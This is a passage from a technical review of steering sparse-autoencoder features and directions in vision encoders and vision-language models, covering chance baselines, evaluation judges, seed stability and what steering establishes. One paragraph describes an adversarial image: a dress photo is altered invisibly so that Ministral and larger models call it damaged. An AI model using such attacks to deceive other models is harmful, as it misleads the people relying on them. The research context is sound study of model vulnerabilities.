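A large enough search can find matches by chance, even with a list of 5,000 words. Joseph and colleagues steered 12,000 features of CLIP. If 12,000 random directions each pushed CLIP towards one word, and all the words were equally likely, each word would get 2.4 directions on average. Finding some feature that produces "dragon" is therefore weak evidence. The evidence would be much stronger if someone had first picked the feature because it fires on pictures of dragons.

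Random steering is unlikely to produce each class equally often, because similar classes split the directions near them. Suppose three class names lie on a circle, with "cat" at 0 degrees, "dog" at 20 and "lorry" at 180, and the class nearest to a random direction wins. "Lorry" wins 47% of the time, "cat" 28% and "dog" 25%, so the chance rate for "lorry" is well above one third. An experimenter can measure this rate by steering with many random directions at the same layer and strength, and counting how often each class wins.

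With two classes, an edit can raise overall accuracy even if it destroys all the information. In the Waterbirds test split, 4,510 of the 5,794 images show landbirds, so an edit that made CLIP always answer "landbird" would score 77.8% overall. That is higher than both the unedited CLIP (68.8%) and the best correction by Joseph and colleagues (70.1%), but worst-group accuracy would fall to zero. In ISIC, always answering "benign" gives an overall accuracy of 80.1%.

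### Similar classes test precision

Suppose an experimenter wants a direction for "tractor" but finds one for farm machinery in general. Its cosine is 0.30 with "tractor", 0.29 with "lawn mower" and 0.05 with every other class name. With a scale of 100 and very strong steering, "tractor" gets nearly all the probability in a list of ten classes that omits "lawn mower". Adding "lawn mower" to the list reduces this to 73%, although the direction has not changed.

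Zaigrajew and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes: tractor, goldfish, cat, husky, banana, pizza, plane, ball, church and iPod. Only cat and husky are at all alike, so recovering the label "cat" is a fairly easy test. An edit that blurs the distinction between a tabby and a Persian cat would not affect accuracy here, but it could on the full ImageNet, which has several kinds of cat and more than a hundred breeds of dog.

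The choice of watermarks makes the test harder in a different way. Pairing each of the ten classes with the name of another gives 90 possible mismatches. Zaigrajew and colleagues report only two, which they chose because the watermark did a lot of harm. This makes sense because steering disparity divides by the harm and becomes unstable when the harm is small, but it means the results describe unusually harmful watermarks. If they used the same 50 photographs per class to choose the watermarks, luck may also have inflated the measured harm. A drop of 8 cats in 50 has a standard error of roughly 2.6 cats, and the largest of many noisy drops tends to be an overestimate.

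CIFAR-100 contains several groups of similar classes, and VS2 improved accuracy most on these. Chatzoudis and colleagues report that accuracy on "tractor" rose from 55% to 80%, and the most common mistake VS2 corrected was "lawn mower". Accuracy on "forest" rose from 35% to 58%, where CLIP had often predicted "pine tree", and on "snake" from 61% to 76%, where it had predicted "worm". If the class list had not included "lawn mower", CLIP would probably have recognised most of these tractors without VS2, leaving little to correct.

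The five classes with the largest gains improved by 15 to 25 points each, but the other 95 improved by only about 2.6 on average. Similarity between classes doesn't predict the gain for a whole collection. CUB-200 and Aircraft both consist of closely related classes, but VS2 with its own dictionary gained 0.93 points on CUB-200 and 2.82 on Aircraft.

### Concepts missing from the list

If a concept is missing from the list of classes, steering along its direction still produces a prediction from the list, because softmax probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose a direction for sand is tested on ten classes that don't include "sand", and its cosine is 0.10 with "church" and 0.05 with the other nine names. At a scale of 100, very strong steering gives "church" a probability of 94%, so the sand direction could be mistaken for an excellent church direction. If the list also included "sand", with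 a cosine of 0.30, "church" would get a probability near zero.

A larger vocabulary makes mislabeling a feature less likely. In the 5,000-word test by Joseph and colleagues, one feature promoted words about helicopters, including "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue". With only the ten ImageNet classes to choose from, it would probably have counted as a feature for "plane".

But 5,000 words can still be too few, and a failure is then hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues describe a sand-like feature that they say has no matching word in their list. Its ten strongest words include "floor", "soil" and "shell", which fit a sandy surface, but also "ring", "rings" and "mouse", which don't. The feature may represent a concept missing from the list, or it may mix two concepts. Adding words such as "dune" or "gravel" could help decide between these explanations. If one of the new words took most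 of the probability, the original list lacked a suitable word.

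## Does steering the image encoder change what a larger model says or draws?

Steering an image encoder can change a language model's description of a picture, even when the language model is unchanged. The main difficulty is that an edit strong enough to add or remove an object often changes other parts of the description too.

Many of these larger models use the encoder's patch tokens rather than its final embedding. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins CLIP to a language model, uses 576 patch tokens per image. A small network called the projector turns each token into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from these vectors and the user's question. An experimenter can steer the language model through the encoder by editing the patch tokens before they reach the projector.

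Since the final embedding isn't used, the experimenter can't predict the result from its cosine similarities with caption embeddings. SigLIP's lack of a class token also matters less here, because a language model that reads SigLIP's patch tokens bypasses the pooling head.

### Inserting and suppressing objects in LLaVA

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on CLIP's patch tokens. To steer LLaVA, they set one feature's coefficient to the same value on every patch, rebuilt the tokens from the dictionary and passed them to the rest of the model.

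In one demonstration, LLaVA was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. As the coefficient of a feature that fires on pencils was raised, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. In another, LLaVA described a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. Lowering the coefficient of the "knife" feature below zero first turned the knives in the description into wooden utensils and then removed them, while the board and the strawberries stayed. A negative coefficient does more than turn a feature off, because it subtracts a direction that the dictionary normally only adds.

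For a broader test, they asked LLaVA to describe the image in exactly one word, before and after setting a feature to 100. They then used CLIP to compare the word with the 16 images that activate the feature most. On a white image, the average similarity over 1,000 features rose from 0.212 to 0.259. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ten features, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263. For scale, a picture scores 0.283 with its correct class name and 0.185 with a random one, so steering covers about half the distance between a random name and a correct one. (The 22% improvement that Pach and colleagues report is the gain on the white image divided by the unsteered score.)

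They don't report a control with random directions. On a white image, any edit that makes LLaVA name an object might raise the similarity to photographs of objects. The ImageNet result makes this explanation less likely, because the unsteered word there presumably already named an object.

A bigger limitation is that Pach and colleagues tested only the dictionary's earliest features, the first 1,000 on the white image and the first 10 on the photographs. This is a Matryoshka dictionary, so its earliest features tend to represent broad concepts. With their default settings, all the tested features belong to the first group of 4,096, so the results may not hold for the narrower features in the rest of the dictionary.

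### Naming a feature with a blank image

Using a white image also makes it easier to tell what caused an answer. If LLaVA answers "bread" about a photograph of a kitchen, the answer may come from the photograph or from the edit. A blank image contains little else to describe, so the answer should reflect the feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) use this to name features automatically. They strengthen a feature while the encoder processes a blank image, then ask the language model to describe the image.

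A name obtained this way describes the feature's effect on the output, and it can differ from a name based on the images that activate the feature most. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the two kinds of name for all 65,536 features of a dictionary trained the same way as Pach and colleagues'. They named each feature with CLIP-Dissect, set its coefficient to 50 and asked LLaVA for one word. The feature named "bathroom" produced "bathroom", but "white wing tips" produced "hair" and "colorful exterior" produced "interior".

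They scored interpretability by how well the CLIP-Dissect name fits the feature's activations, and steerability by the similarity between that name and LLaVA's word. The 19% of features mentioned earlier as both interpretable and steerable scored above average on both measures. The two measures are only weakly related. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the others. A clear set of top images is therefore only slight evidence that a feature will steer LLaVA.

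Names from blank images can also be unreliable, because a language model asked for a word will give one even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Steering with random directions would show which words come up regardless of the feature.

### Removing weak features and adding chosen ones

Because many features steer poorly, Kulkarni and colleagues built CB-SAE, a dictionary that leaves out the worst ones. They summed each feature's interpretability and steerability scores and kept only the 30,000 features with the highest totals. They then trained new features for any concepts on a user's list that were missing from the remaining dictionary, using CLIP's zero-shot scores as labels so that nobody had to annotate images.

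Missing concepts are a problem for unsupervised dictionaries. The original dictionary covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on.

The abstract reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. The second figure appears to contain an arithmetic error. For a version of LLaVA that uses DINOv2, steerability rose from 0.179 to 0.192 in one test and from 0.177 to 0.189 in the other, gains of about 7% each. The paper gives their average as 14%, which is their sum. With the correct value, the overall gain in steerability is about 12%. The gains also vary widely between models, from 2.1% for UnCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP's representation of an image, to 27.5% for LLaVA with CLIP.

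The scores for LLaVA with CLIP show where the gain comes from:

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, all other features at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added from the user's list | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

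Deleting features with low scores automatically raises the average score. The features that Kulkarni and colleagues kept have a slightly higher average steerability without the added features than with them, so the whole improvement comes from the deletions. No existing feature steers any better than before. The benefit of CB-SAE is that users can request a feature for a specific concept, and that feature steers somewhat better than the average original one.

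### When boosting corrupts the answer

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a separate dictionary by training a CLIP model from scratch to output 55,296 non-negative numbers, about 0.5% of them active at a time. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 77.0%, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Most of its features respond to both images and text, unlike those of ordinary CLIP dictionaries. One can therefore find the features for "cat" by running the word through the text encoder, then edit the same features in an image.

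They attached this encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained the two to work together. The language model had thus adapted to the sparse features before any steering, so the results may not carry over to a standard encoder with a dictionary added afterwards.

Qin and colleagues asked the model to briefly name the main subject of each of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet. For each image, they set the strongest features of the correct label to zero and the strongest features of a randomly chosen label to a fixed strength. They then used a sentence-embedding model to measure how close the answer was to each label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. But at high strengths, the risk of a corrupted answer rose sharply with the number of edited features. Qin and colleagues recommend editing one or two features at a strength of 2.

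Qin and colleagues always suppressed one concept while boosting another, so it is hard to say how well suppression works alone. The answers moved further from the correct label as the strength of the new label increased, so the new concept must have displaced some of the old one. Steering can also corrupt an answer, and an incoherent answer looks like successful suppression because it is unlike the correct label. Qin and colleagues detected corruption by looking for abnormally long answers, so they would miss short nonsense.

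### A language model as the judge

A judge that reads the whole answer can separate these cases. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge compare descriptions of 100 COCO photographs before and after an object's removal or replacement. The judge gives 0 if the edit fails, which for removal means the description still names the object. It gives 1 if the edit works but the description now includes details that are not in the picture, and 2 if the edit works without adding such details.

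VISTA trains the projector so that a dictionary made for the language model can also reconstruct image tokens. It then edits those tokens inside the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged. The VISTA paper compares this with two methods that edit CLIP. One is the approach of Pach and colleagues, which the paper calls VisionSAE, and the other is PatchSAE, a dictionary trained on CLIP's patch tokens. I-JEPA, like DINOv2, is an image encoder trained without captions.

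| Method | Encoder | Removal: scores of 2, 1, 0 | Removal, mean | Replacement: scores of 2, 1, 0 | Replacement, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionSAE, all patches | CLIP | 11, 84, 5 | 1.06 | 8, 49, 43 | 0.65 |
| VisionSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 24, 23, 53 | 0.71 | 23, 14, 63 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 5, 55, 40 | 0.65 | 34, 31, 35 | 0.99 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 18, 4, 78 | 0.40 | 7, 4, 89 | 0.18 |
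| VISTA | I-JEPA | 8, 25, 67 | 0.41 | 17, 47, 36 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 47, 49, 4 | 1.43 | 59, 28, 13 | 1.46 |

In the first row, editing all of CLIP's patches removed the object's name from 95% of descriptions, but the judge found that 84 of those 95 descriptions included something that wasn't in the picture. Checking only for the name would therefore overstate the success rate. Restricting the edit to the object's patches raised the number of clean removals from 11 to 24, but the object then remained in 53 descriptions.

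VISTA works far better with DINOv2 than with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to where each encoder stores a concept. With the language model used in the table, the token that most strongly activates a concept such as "cat" lay inside the object's bounding box in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. If CLIP stores "cat" partly in patches outside the cat, such as those showing a sofa, editing the cat's patches leaves much of the concept in place.

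This doesn't mean CLIP is hard to steer in general, since every direct edit of CLIP in the table beat VISTA on CLIP. The comparison with VisionSAE may also be unfair. Kravets and colleagues describe its dictionary as trained on CLIP's global token, but Pach and colleagues steered with one they had trained on patch tokens. SigLIP wasn't among the encoders. SigLIP 2 might do better than CLIP here because its additional image-only losses act on the patch tokens, but this needs testing.

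Some failures also don't affect the judge's score. Its rules penalise new details but not lost ones, so a description reduced to "a photograph" would get a 2 for removal. The judge also reads only the description, so it can't detect whether the language model still has information about the object. The model might leave a knife out of its description but still answer yes to "Is there a knife?".

The language model being steered also fills in gaps in the image tokens. When Kravets and colleagues edited the tokens to remove a cat from a couch, the new description had a person sitting there. A fluent description therefore doesn't mean that the edited tokens represent a coherent scene.

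Simple similarity scores have worse problems. Gu and colleagues generated text descriptions of 200 DINOv3 features from four kinds of visual evidence. Using these descriptions, a language model had an accuracy of 62.9% to 67.3% in the two-image test described earlier, while the CLIP similarity between descriptions and images stayed between 0.202 and 0.204. CLIP similarity probably doesn't capture details as fine as bird plumage.

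### Comparing side effects at equal success

A question with a known answer removes the need for a judge. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) steered an object's attributes and counted a success only if the model's next word was the target, such as "red" in answer to a question about colour. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, whose developers adapted its image encoder from SigLIP 2. Their results are therefore some of the most relevant evidence for SigLIP, although they made the edit after the projector, where the image tokens enter the language model.

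Their method, DaP, takes its directions from the language model. For a fixed question, it measures how the language model's internal state just before answering responds to small changes in the object's average token $\hat v$. Averaged over a few images, these slopes form a matrix $J$. With $w$ as the vector that the language model uses to score a word, the edit to each token $v_i$ of the object is

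$$\delta = J^\top (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{source}}), \qquad v_i' = v_i + \alpha\,\lVert \hat v \rVert\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the object's average token, so this is a large change.

At that strength, DaP changed the reported colour to the target in 83.5% of cases, using 16 images for each of four colours. A linear classifier reached 57.0% and class averages reached 39.8%, both with 256 images per colour. For colours not used to fit DaP, its success rate was 25.2%. Results were similar on Idefics3-8B, which uses the original SigLIP, with 77.0% for the four colours and 22.8% for the others.

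Object names were harder to change, with a success rate of 43.8% on Qwen3-VL-4B. With 16 images per class, the linear classifier identified the right name out of four in 86.8% of cases, but its directions changed the reported name in only 9.7%.

DaP's high success rate is unsurprising because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small step changes the answer most. Side effects are a more informative test, but a fair comparison requires equal success rates, since an edit that changes little also has few side effects. de Senneville and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each method until it succeeded in 40% of cases, then asked about unrelated properties of the same object.

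| Direction | Single attributes: unrelated answer flips | Single attributes: object's name changes | Attribute types: unrelated answer flips | Attribute types: object's name changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 6.3% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Linear classifier | 6.2% | 16.8% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| DaP | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The single attributes are 570 yes-or-no properties such as "blurry", and the attribute types are colour, material, shape and activity. DaP had the fewest side effects in every column. For single attributes, it changed the object's name about a quarter as often as the other methods did, but those methods learned from only 16 positive and 16 negative images. For attribute types, the other methods had 256 images per concept, and the classifier came close to DaP. So part of DaP's advantage is that it needs less data.

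Indirect questions test whether an edit also changes what the model infers from the edited attribute. When de Senneville and colleagues changed the material of a wooden dock, the model's maintenance advice switched from rot and worn planks to rust and corrosion. After they removed "blurry" from a moving taxi, the model described it as stopped. These are selected examples. The researchers note that with four simultaneous edits, the model didn't always mention every new attribute, and the result depended on the wording of the question.

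They also changed the pixels of a photograph of a dress until the encoder's output moved towards "damaged". The photograph looked the same to people, but Ministral 3 3B no longer described the dress as in good condition. The attack also worked on larger models of the same family. An actual image can therefore produce this kind of shift, so someone could use such directions to deceive a model without access to its internals at the time of the attack.

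### Turning edited features back into pictures

An image generator can show effects that are hard to put into words. Gytis Daujotas described early experiments with one in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2024. Daujotas trained a dictionary on CLIP image embeddings, changed individual features and had a generator draw the results. The dictionary was not very sparse by the standards of later work. Qin and colleagues found that more than 10,000 of its features were active per image. Images that shared a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.521, only slightly higher than the 0.485 for ImageNet images in general.

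Kulkarni and colleagues steered UnCLIP in a similar way and compared each new picture with the feature's top images. The average similarity was 0.64 to 0.65 for the original dictionary and 0.66 for CB-SAE. They don't give the similarity for unsteered pictures, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from steering. Some edits made UnCLIP return noise.

For the SigLIP 2 pictures mentioned earlier, Gu and colleagues edited the patch tokens just before the encoder's last layer. In one example, strengthening the same feature added green herbs to three photographs.

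The decoder that draws these pictures can mislead, because it produces a picture even when the tokens are unlike those of any real image. As a check, Gu and colleagues fed the new picture back into the encoder and measured the feature again. Individual patch features had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gu and colleagues don't specify which encoder this result is from.

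They measured changes in other features only on DINOv3, because the test uses features of the class token, which SigLIP 2 doesn't have. The decoder draws from patch tokens, so they had to change each class-token feature indirectly, by editing the patches that influence it. They compared two methods, using edits of equal size. One followed the gradient directly, and the other combined the 256 patch features with the most influence on the target.

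| Change in the target feature | Gradient | 256 patch features |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the encoder | +342.5 | +99.8 |
| After drawing the picture and encoding it again | −18.5 | +33.9 |

The gradient had by far the larger effect inside the encoder, but the picture it produced had collapsed, and the feature ended up weaker than before. Combining more than about 32 patch features also changed the target more relative to other features. Gu and colleagues also tried the difference of means between images with high and low values of the feature. This barely changed the target, and changed it little more than it changed the average other feature.

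## Would another training run find the same direction?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. Suppose that turning off a "beach" feature makes SigLIP stop recognising beaches, but a second dictionary trained on the same activations has no feature with that effect. The result depends on one training run and is weak evidence about SigLIP itself. Directions from labelled images are less prone to this problem. The same images always give the same difference of means, and the other averaging formulas give almost the same vector.

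### How much dictionaries change with the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for the language model Llama 3 8B recurred across seeds. L1 dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses. On SigLIP 2, as described earlier, the features with the most energy recurred and the rest hardly did.

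Instability would matter less if the unstable features had little effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable feature has a weak effect. They also argue that a group of unstable features can span a subspace that recurs in every run, even though each run divides it up differently.

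Even when two training runs find the same subspace, their features may not produce the same edits. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs can represent the activation (2, 1) exactly. Removing the first feature leaves (0, 1) in the first run and (0.5, −0.5) in the second. Removing the second run's other feature leaves (1.5, 1.5), so neither of its features reproduces the first run's edit.

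*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed stabilising dictionaries by building each direction as a weighted average of real activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced the reported stability to every run starting from the same cluster centres, which made the dictionaries identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start on the language model Pythia-160m, the average distance between two dictionaries after training (one minus the cosine to the nearest direction) was about 0.35 with the archetypal method and 0.17 with ordinary TopK. They also warn that cosines exaggerate agreement unless the average activation is subtracted first. For cluster centres in DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.30 before subtraction and about zero after.

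Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found more consistent directions across runs by changing how training computes the coefficients. Their method replaces the usual one-step encoder with an optimisation problem solved for each activation, which takes more computation. On CLIP ViT-B/16, about 9,000 of 12,288 directions had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for an L1 dictionary. They didn't test SigLIP, and they compared directions and coefficients, not the effects of edits.

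### Comparing the edits themselves

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects directly, on SigLIP and DINOv2. The test has four steps:

1. Train five L1 dictionaries on the same layer, changing only the seed, and sample 128 features from each.
2. Match each sampled feature to one feature in each of the other four dictionaries, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. This gives 640 × 4 = 2,560 pairs.
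3. Remove a feature's contribution from every token, run the rest of the encoder, and record the change $\delta$ in all the output tokens. Do the same separately with its match to get $\delta'$.
4. Compare the two changes on 500 images that played no part in training the dictionaries:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if this output error is at most 0.25. A match with no effect would score 1, and one with an equally large but perpendicular effect would score 2. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much would score exactly 0.25, so a pair can pass even if the two effects differ somewhat in size.

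Li designed the test on the first setting in the table, then changed one thing at a time to get the other three. "Close matches" are pairs of features whose dictionary directions have a cosine above 0.7 and whose encoder rows (the vectors used to compute each feature's score) do too.

| Setting | Features | Close matches | Pairs that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 (design) | 6,144 | 1,301 | 1,038 | 40.5% |
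| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 11.9% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 69.9% |

On SigLIP, about two in five removals had nearly the same effect with another run's dictionary. The model was the original base version at 224 pixels, and layer 11 is its second-to-last layer, since Li counts from 1. The result hardly depends on the images, as 1,045 pairs passed on 500 new images. It also holds for the pooled embedding, where 1,094 pairs (42.7%) passed. A stricter limit of 0.1 on the output error lowers the share to 33.7%, and a looser limit of 0.5 raises it to 46.3%.

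Changing the encoder from DINOv2 to SigLIP made almost no difference. Halving the dictionary raised the share from 40.5% to 69.9%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 11.9%. Someone who wants reproducible edits might therefore prefer a smaller dictionary, although it has room for fewer concepts. Li didn't vary dictionary size on SigLIP.

The passes are concentrated in certain features. If every SigLIP pair had an independent 41.3% chance of passing, about 19 of the 640 features (3%) would pass with all four of their matches. In fact, 211 (33%) did. These features account for 844 of the 1,057 passes, and the other 429 features passed in only about 12% of their pairs. An experimenter can therefore learn a lot about a feature by training a few more dictionaries and checking whether its effect recurs.

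Li's controls show that a pair is very unlikely to pass by chance. None of 3,200 pairs passed on SigLIP when the second dictionary had random directions, and none of 2,560 passed when Li trained it on artificial Gaussian activations with the same covariance as the real ones. One such pair passed in the smaller DINOv2 setting, and Li didn't run this control at layer 6. In a third control, Li kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the matches between features. None of 1,536 shuffled pairs passed, while 230 of the 512 correct pairs for the same features did.

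These results only show the effect of changing the seed, because all five dictionaries were trained on the same 4,000 photographs. Dictionaries trained on different photographs could agree less, since *Archetypal SAE* reports that small changes to the training data can change a dictionary considerably. Li also could not tell whether the features that pass keep their meaning. Li named features using the outlines of objects in COCO photographs, and only 11 of the 640 SigLIP features got a name that held up on a second set of images.

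### Several features in place of one

A feature may have no single match because the other dictionary splits it into several. A "beer" feature in one run might correspond to separate features for bottles, glasses and foam in another. Li tested this by building replacements from several features, using two methods. A greedy search added up to eight features, one at a time, as long as each brought their combined contribution closer to the original feature's. Ridge regression fitted a weighted sum of all 6,144 features.

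On SigLIP, the single matches passed 1,057 times, the greedy combinations 1,058 times and the weighted sums 1,104 times. Among the 1,222 pairs that were not close matches, the greedy search made none pass and ridge regression made four pass. For 1,088 of these pairs, the greedy search found no feature worth adding. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures. Both runs may instead cover the same activations but divide them differently, as in the toy plane.

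### Why nearly identical directions can fail

A feature's direction is only half of what its removal does. The other half is its activity, meaning which tokens it is active on and how strongly. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' lists of coefficients over all tokens, and $r$ the length of the second list divided by that of the first. If the first feature's total contribution has length 1, the second has length $r$, and their dot product is $rc\rho$. The squared distance between them is therefore

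$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Li calls this the layer error. It is the same comparison as the output error, but made at the edited layer, before the rest of the encoder runs.

Suppose the directions agree at 0.98, the activity agrees at 0.85 and the lengths are equal. The layer error is

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.98 \times 0.85 = 0.33$$

This error is above 0.25, so the pair fails even though the directions are nearly identical. Rescaling the second feature to the best possible length would only reduce the error to 0.31. If the features had equal lengths and kept their current directions, their activity would have to agree at 0.89 or better for the pair to pass.

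Li also demonstrated this with altered copies of each dictionary that kept every direction but moved the encoder rows to other features. Each feature had a cosine of 1 with its match but fired at the wrong times, and none of these pairs passed.

The formula also suggests that a pair of features can fail to agree when removed but still agree when added. In their count on CLIP, Joseph and colleagues set a feature's coefficient to 150 on every patch. If that is far above its normal values, both features add nearly the same amount everywhere, so $\rho$ and $r$ are close to 1. For directions that agree at 0.98, the error is then about $2 - 2 \times 0.98 = 0.04$. A feature could therefore pass a strong steering test in every run even if removing it had a different effect each time. This is still a prediction, because Li tested only removal.

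### Predicting which removals carry over

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li tried two shortcuts. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the cosine similarity is at least 0.96 between the directions and at least 0.71 between the encoder rows. The layer rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25. Li set the cosine rule before measuring the three test settings, but added the layer rule and the shuffled-match control afterwards.

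On SigLIP, the layer rule was wrong for 23 of the 2,560 pairs and the cosine rule for 66. On the fresh images, with a threshold of 0.246 fitted to the design setting, the layer rule was wrong for 27 pairs and the cosine rule for 56. At the pooled embedding, the errors rose to 62 for the layer rule and 105 for the cosine rule. Excluding the computation they share, the layer rule takes 0.008 seconds per pair on SigLIP and the full test takes 0.136.

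Almost all of the cosine rule's errors were rejections of pairs that passed. Of the 993 SigLIP pairs it accepted, only one failed. So in trained dictionaries, features with very similar directions and encoder rows usually have similar effects, and cases like the worked example are rare among them.

Agreement at the edited layer doesn't always persist through to the output. One DINOv2 pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45 on images Li had not used before. The later layers evidently amplified a small difference. When an edit's final effect matters, Li recommends screening pairs by layer error and then running the full test.

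### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

A feature that recurs could still be a poor description of the encoder, so it helps to compare trained dictionaries with ones whose training was restricted. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison on two language models, Gemma-2-2B (layers 12 and 19) and Llama-3-8B (layer 16). One baseline had random directions that never changed. Another let the directions move during training, but only while they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had random encoder rows, which largely determine when each feature fires.

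The editing test swaps feature values between two words. For example, after features from "Tokyo" replace those of "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma. "Single-feature detection" measures how accurately a concept, such as a topic or a programming language, can be recognised from one feature.

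| Dictionary | Variance explained | Single-feature detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder rows | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary with directions kept near random also scored nearly as well on interpretability as the trained dictionary. A language model's descriptions of the dictionary features predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.88 for the near-random dictionary and 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

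The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that baselines "match" trained dictionaries, but it uses the best baseline for each measure. Only the directions kept near random matched the trained ones at editing. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, since it preserves every other fact, so the 0.55 for random directions is close to the score for no effect. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the comparison there is not very informative. Across all the settings, trained dictionaries were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on single-feature detection.

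Training can still move a "near random" direction toward a concept. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a perpendicular concept direction satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers that cosine to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, so this freedom to move explains only part of the baseline's success.

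In a test on artificial activations with 3,200 known true directions, three of four kinds of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true directions.

For image encoders, Korznikov and colleagues only looked at example pictures, comparing dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues had trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 with copies that had random weights. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Nobody appears to have run the full set of baselines on SigLIP. Li's random-direction dictionaries offer a partial check. They explained 86% of the variance at SigLIP's layer 11, nearly as much as the trained ones (90%), but used 929 active features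 per token instead of 223. Reconstruction therefore barely distinguishes trained from random dictionaries. The output test distinguishes them completely, but it only checks whether a trained feature's effect recurs in a random dictionary, not how well the random directions themselves could steer SigLIP.

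## What can a steering test establish, and what can it not?

A steering effect can recur in every training run and still support a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If adding a "watermark" direction makes SigLIP match a photograph to the word "watermark", an experimenter might draw any of four conclusions, each of which needs its own experiment.

| The direction is | Meaning | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
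| Readable | The concept can be read from the vector | Predict the concept on images that played no part in finding the direction |
| Effective | Changing the direction changes the output | Add or remove the direction, and compare with other directions of equal size |
| Used | The encoder relies on the direction for ordinary images | Erase it from unaltered photographs and see whether answers that depend on the concept get worse |
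| Specific | The direction stands for this concept and nothing else | Measure what the edit does to other concepts |

### Readable, effective and used can come apart

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested whether eight frozen models, including CLIP and a large SigLIP, encode the direction from which a camera views a scene. The rendered scenes show a red and a blue sphere whose centres stay at the same pixels while the camera moves. A linear readout could still rely on the sizes of the spheres and their shadows, so Ding also tested camera positions outside the range used to fit it. The error there was 6 to 8 degrees for seven of the models, including SigLIP. A small network given only measurements of the objects and shadows was off by 63 degrees. Viewing direction can therefore be read from SigLIP in a form that carries over to new camera positions.

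Ding edited only one model, PixArt-α, an image generator. Its features trace a circle in a plane as the camera moves around, and later layers pick up direction information from that plane. But when Ding moved the features to a new point on the circle during generation, the objects changed but not the viewpoint. It is still unknown whether SigLIP uses viewing direction.

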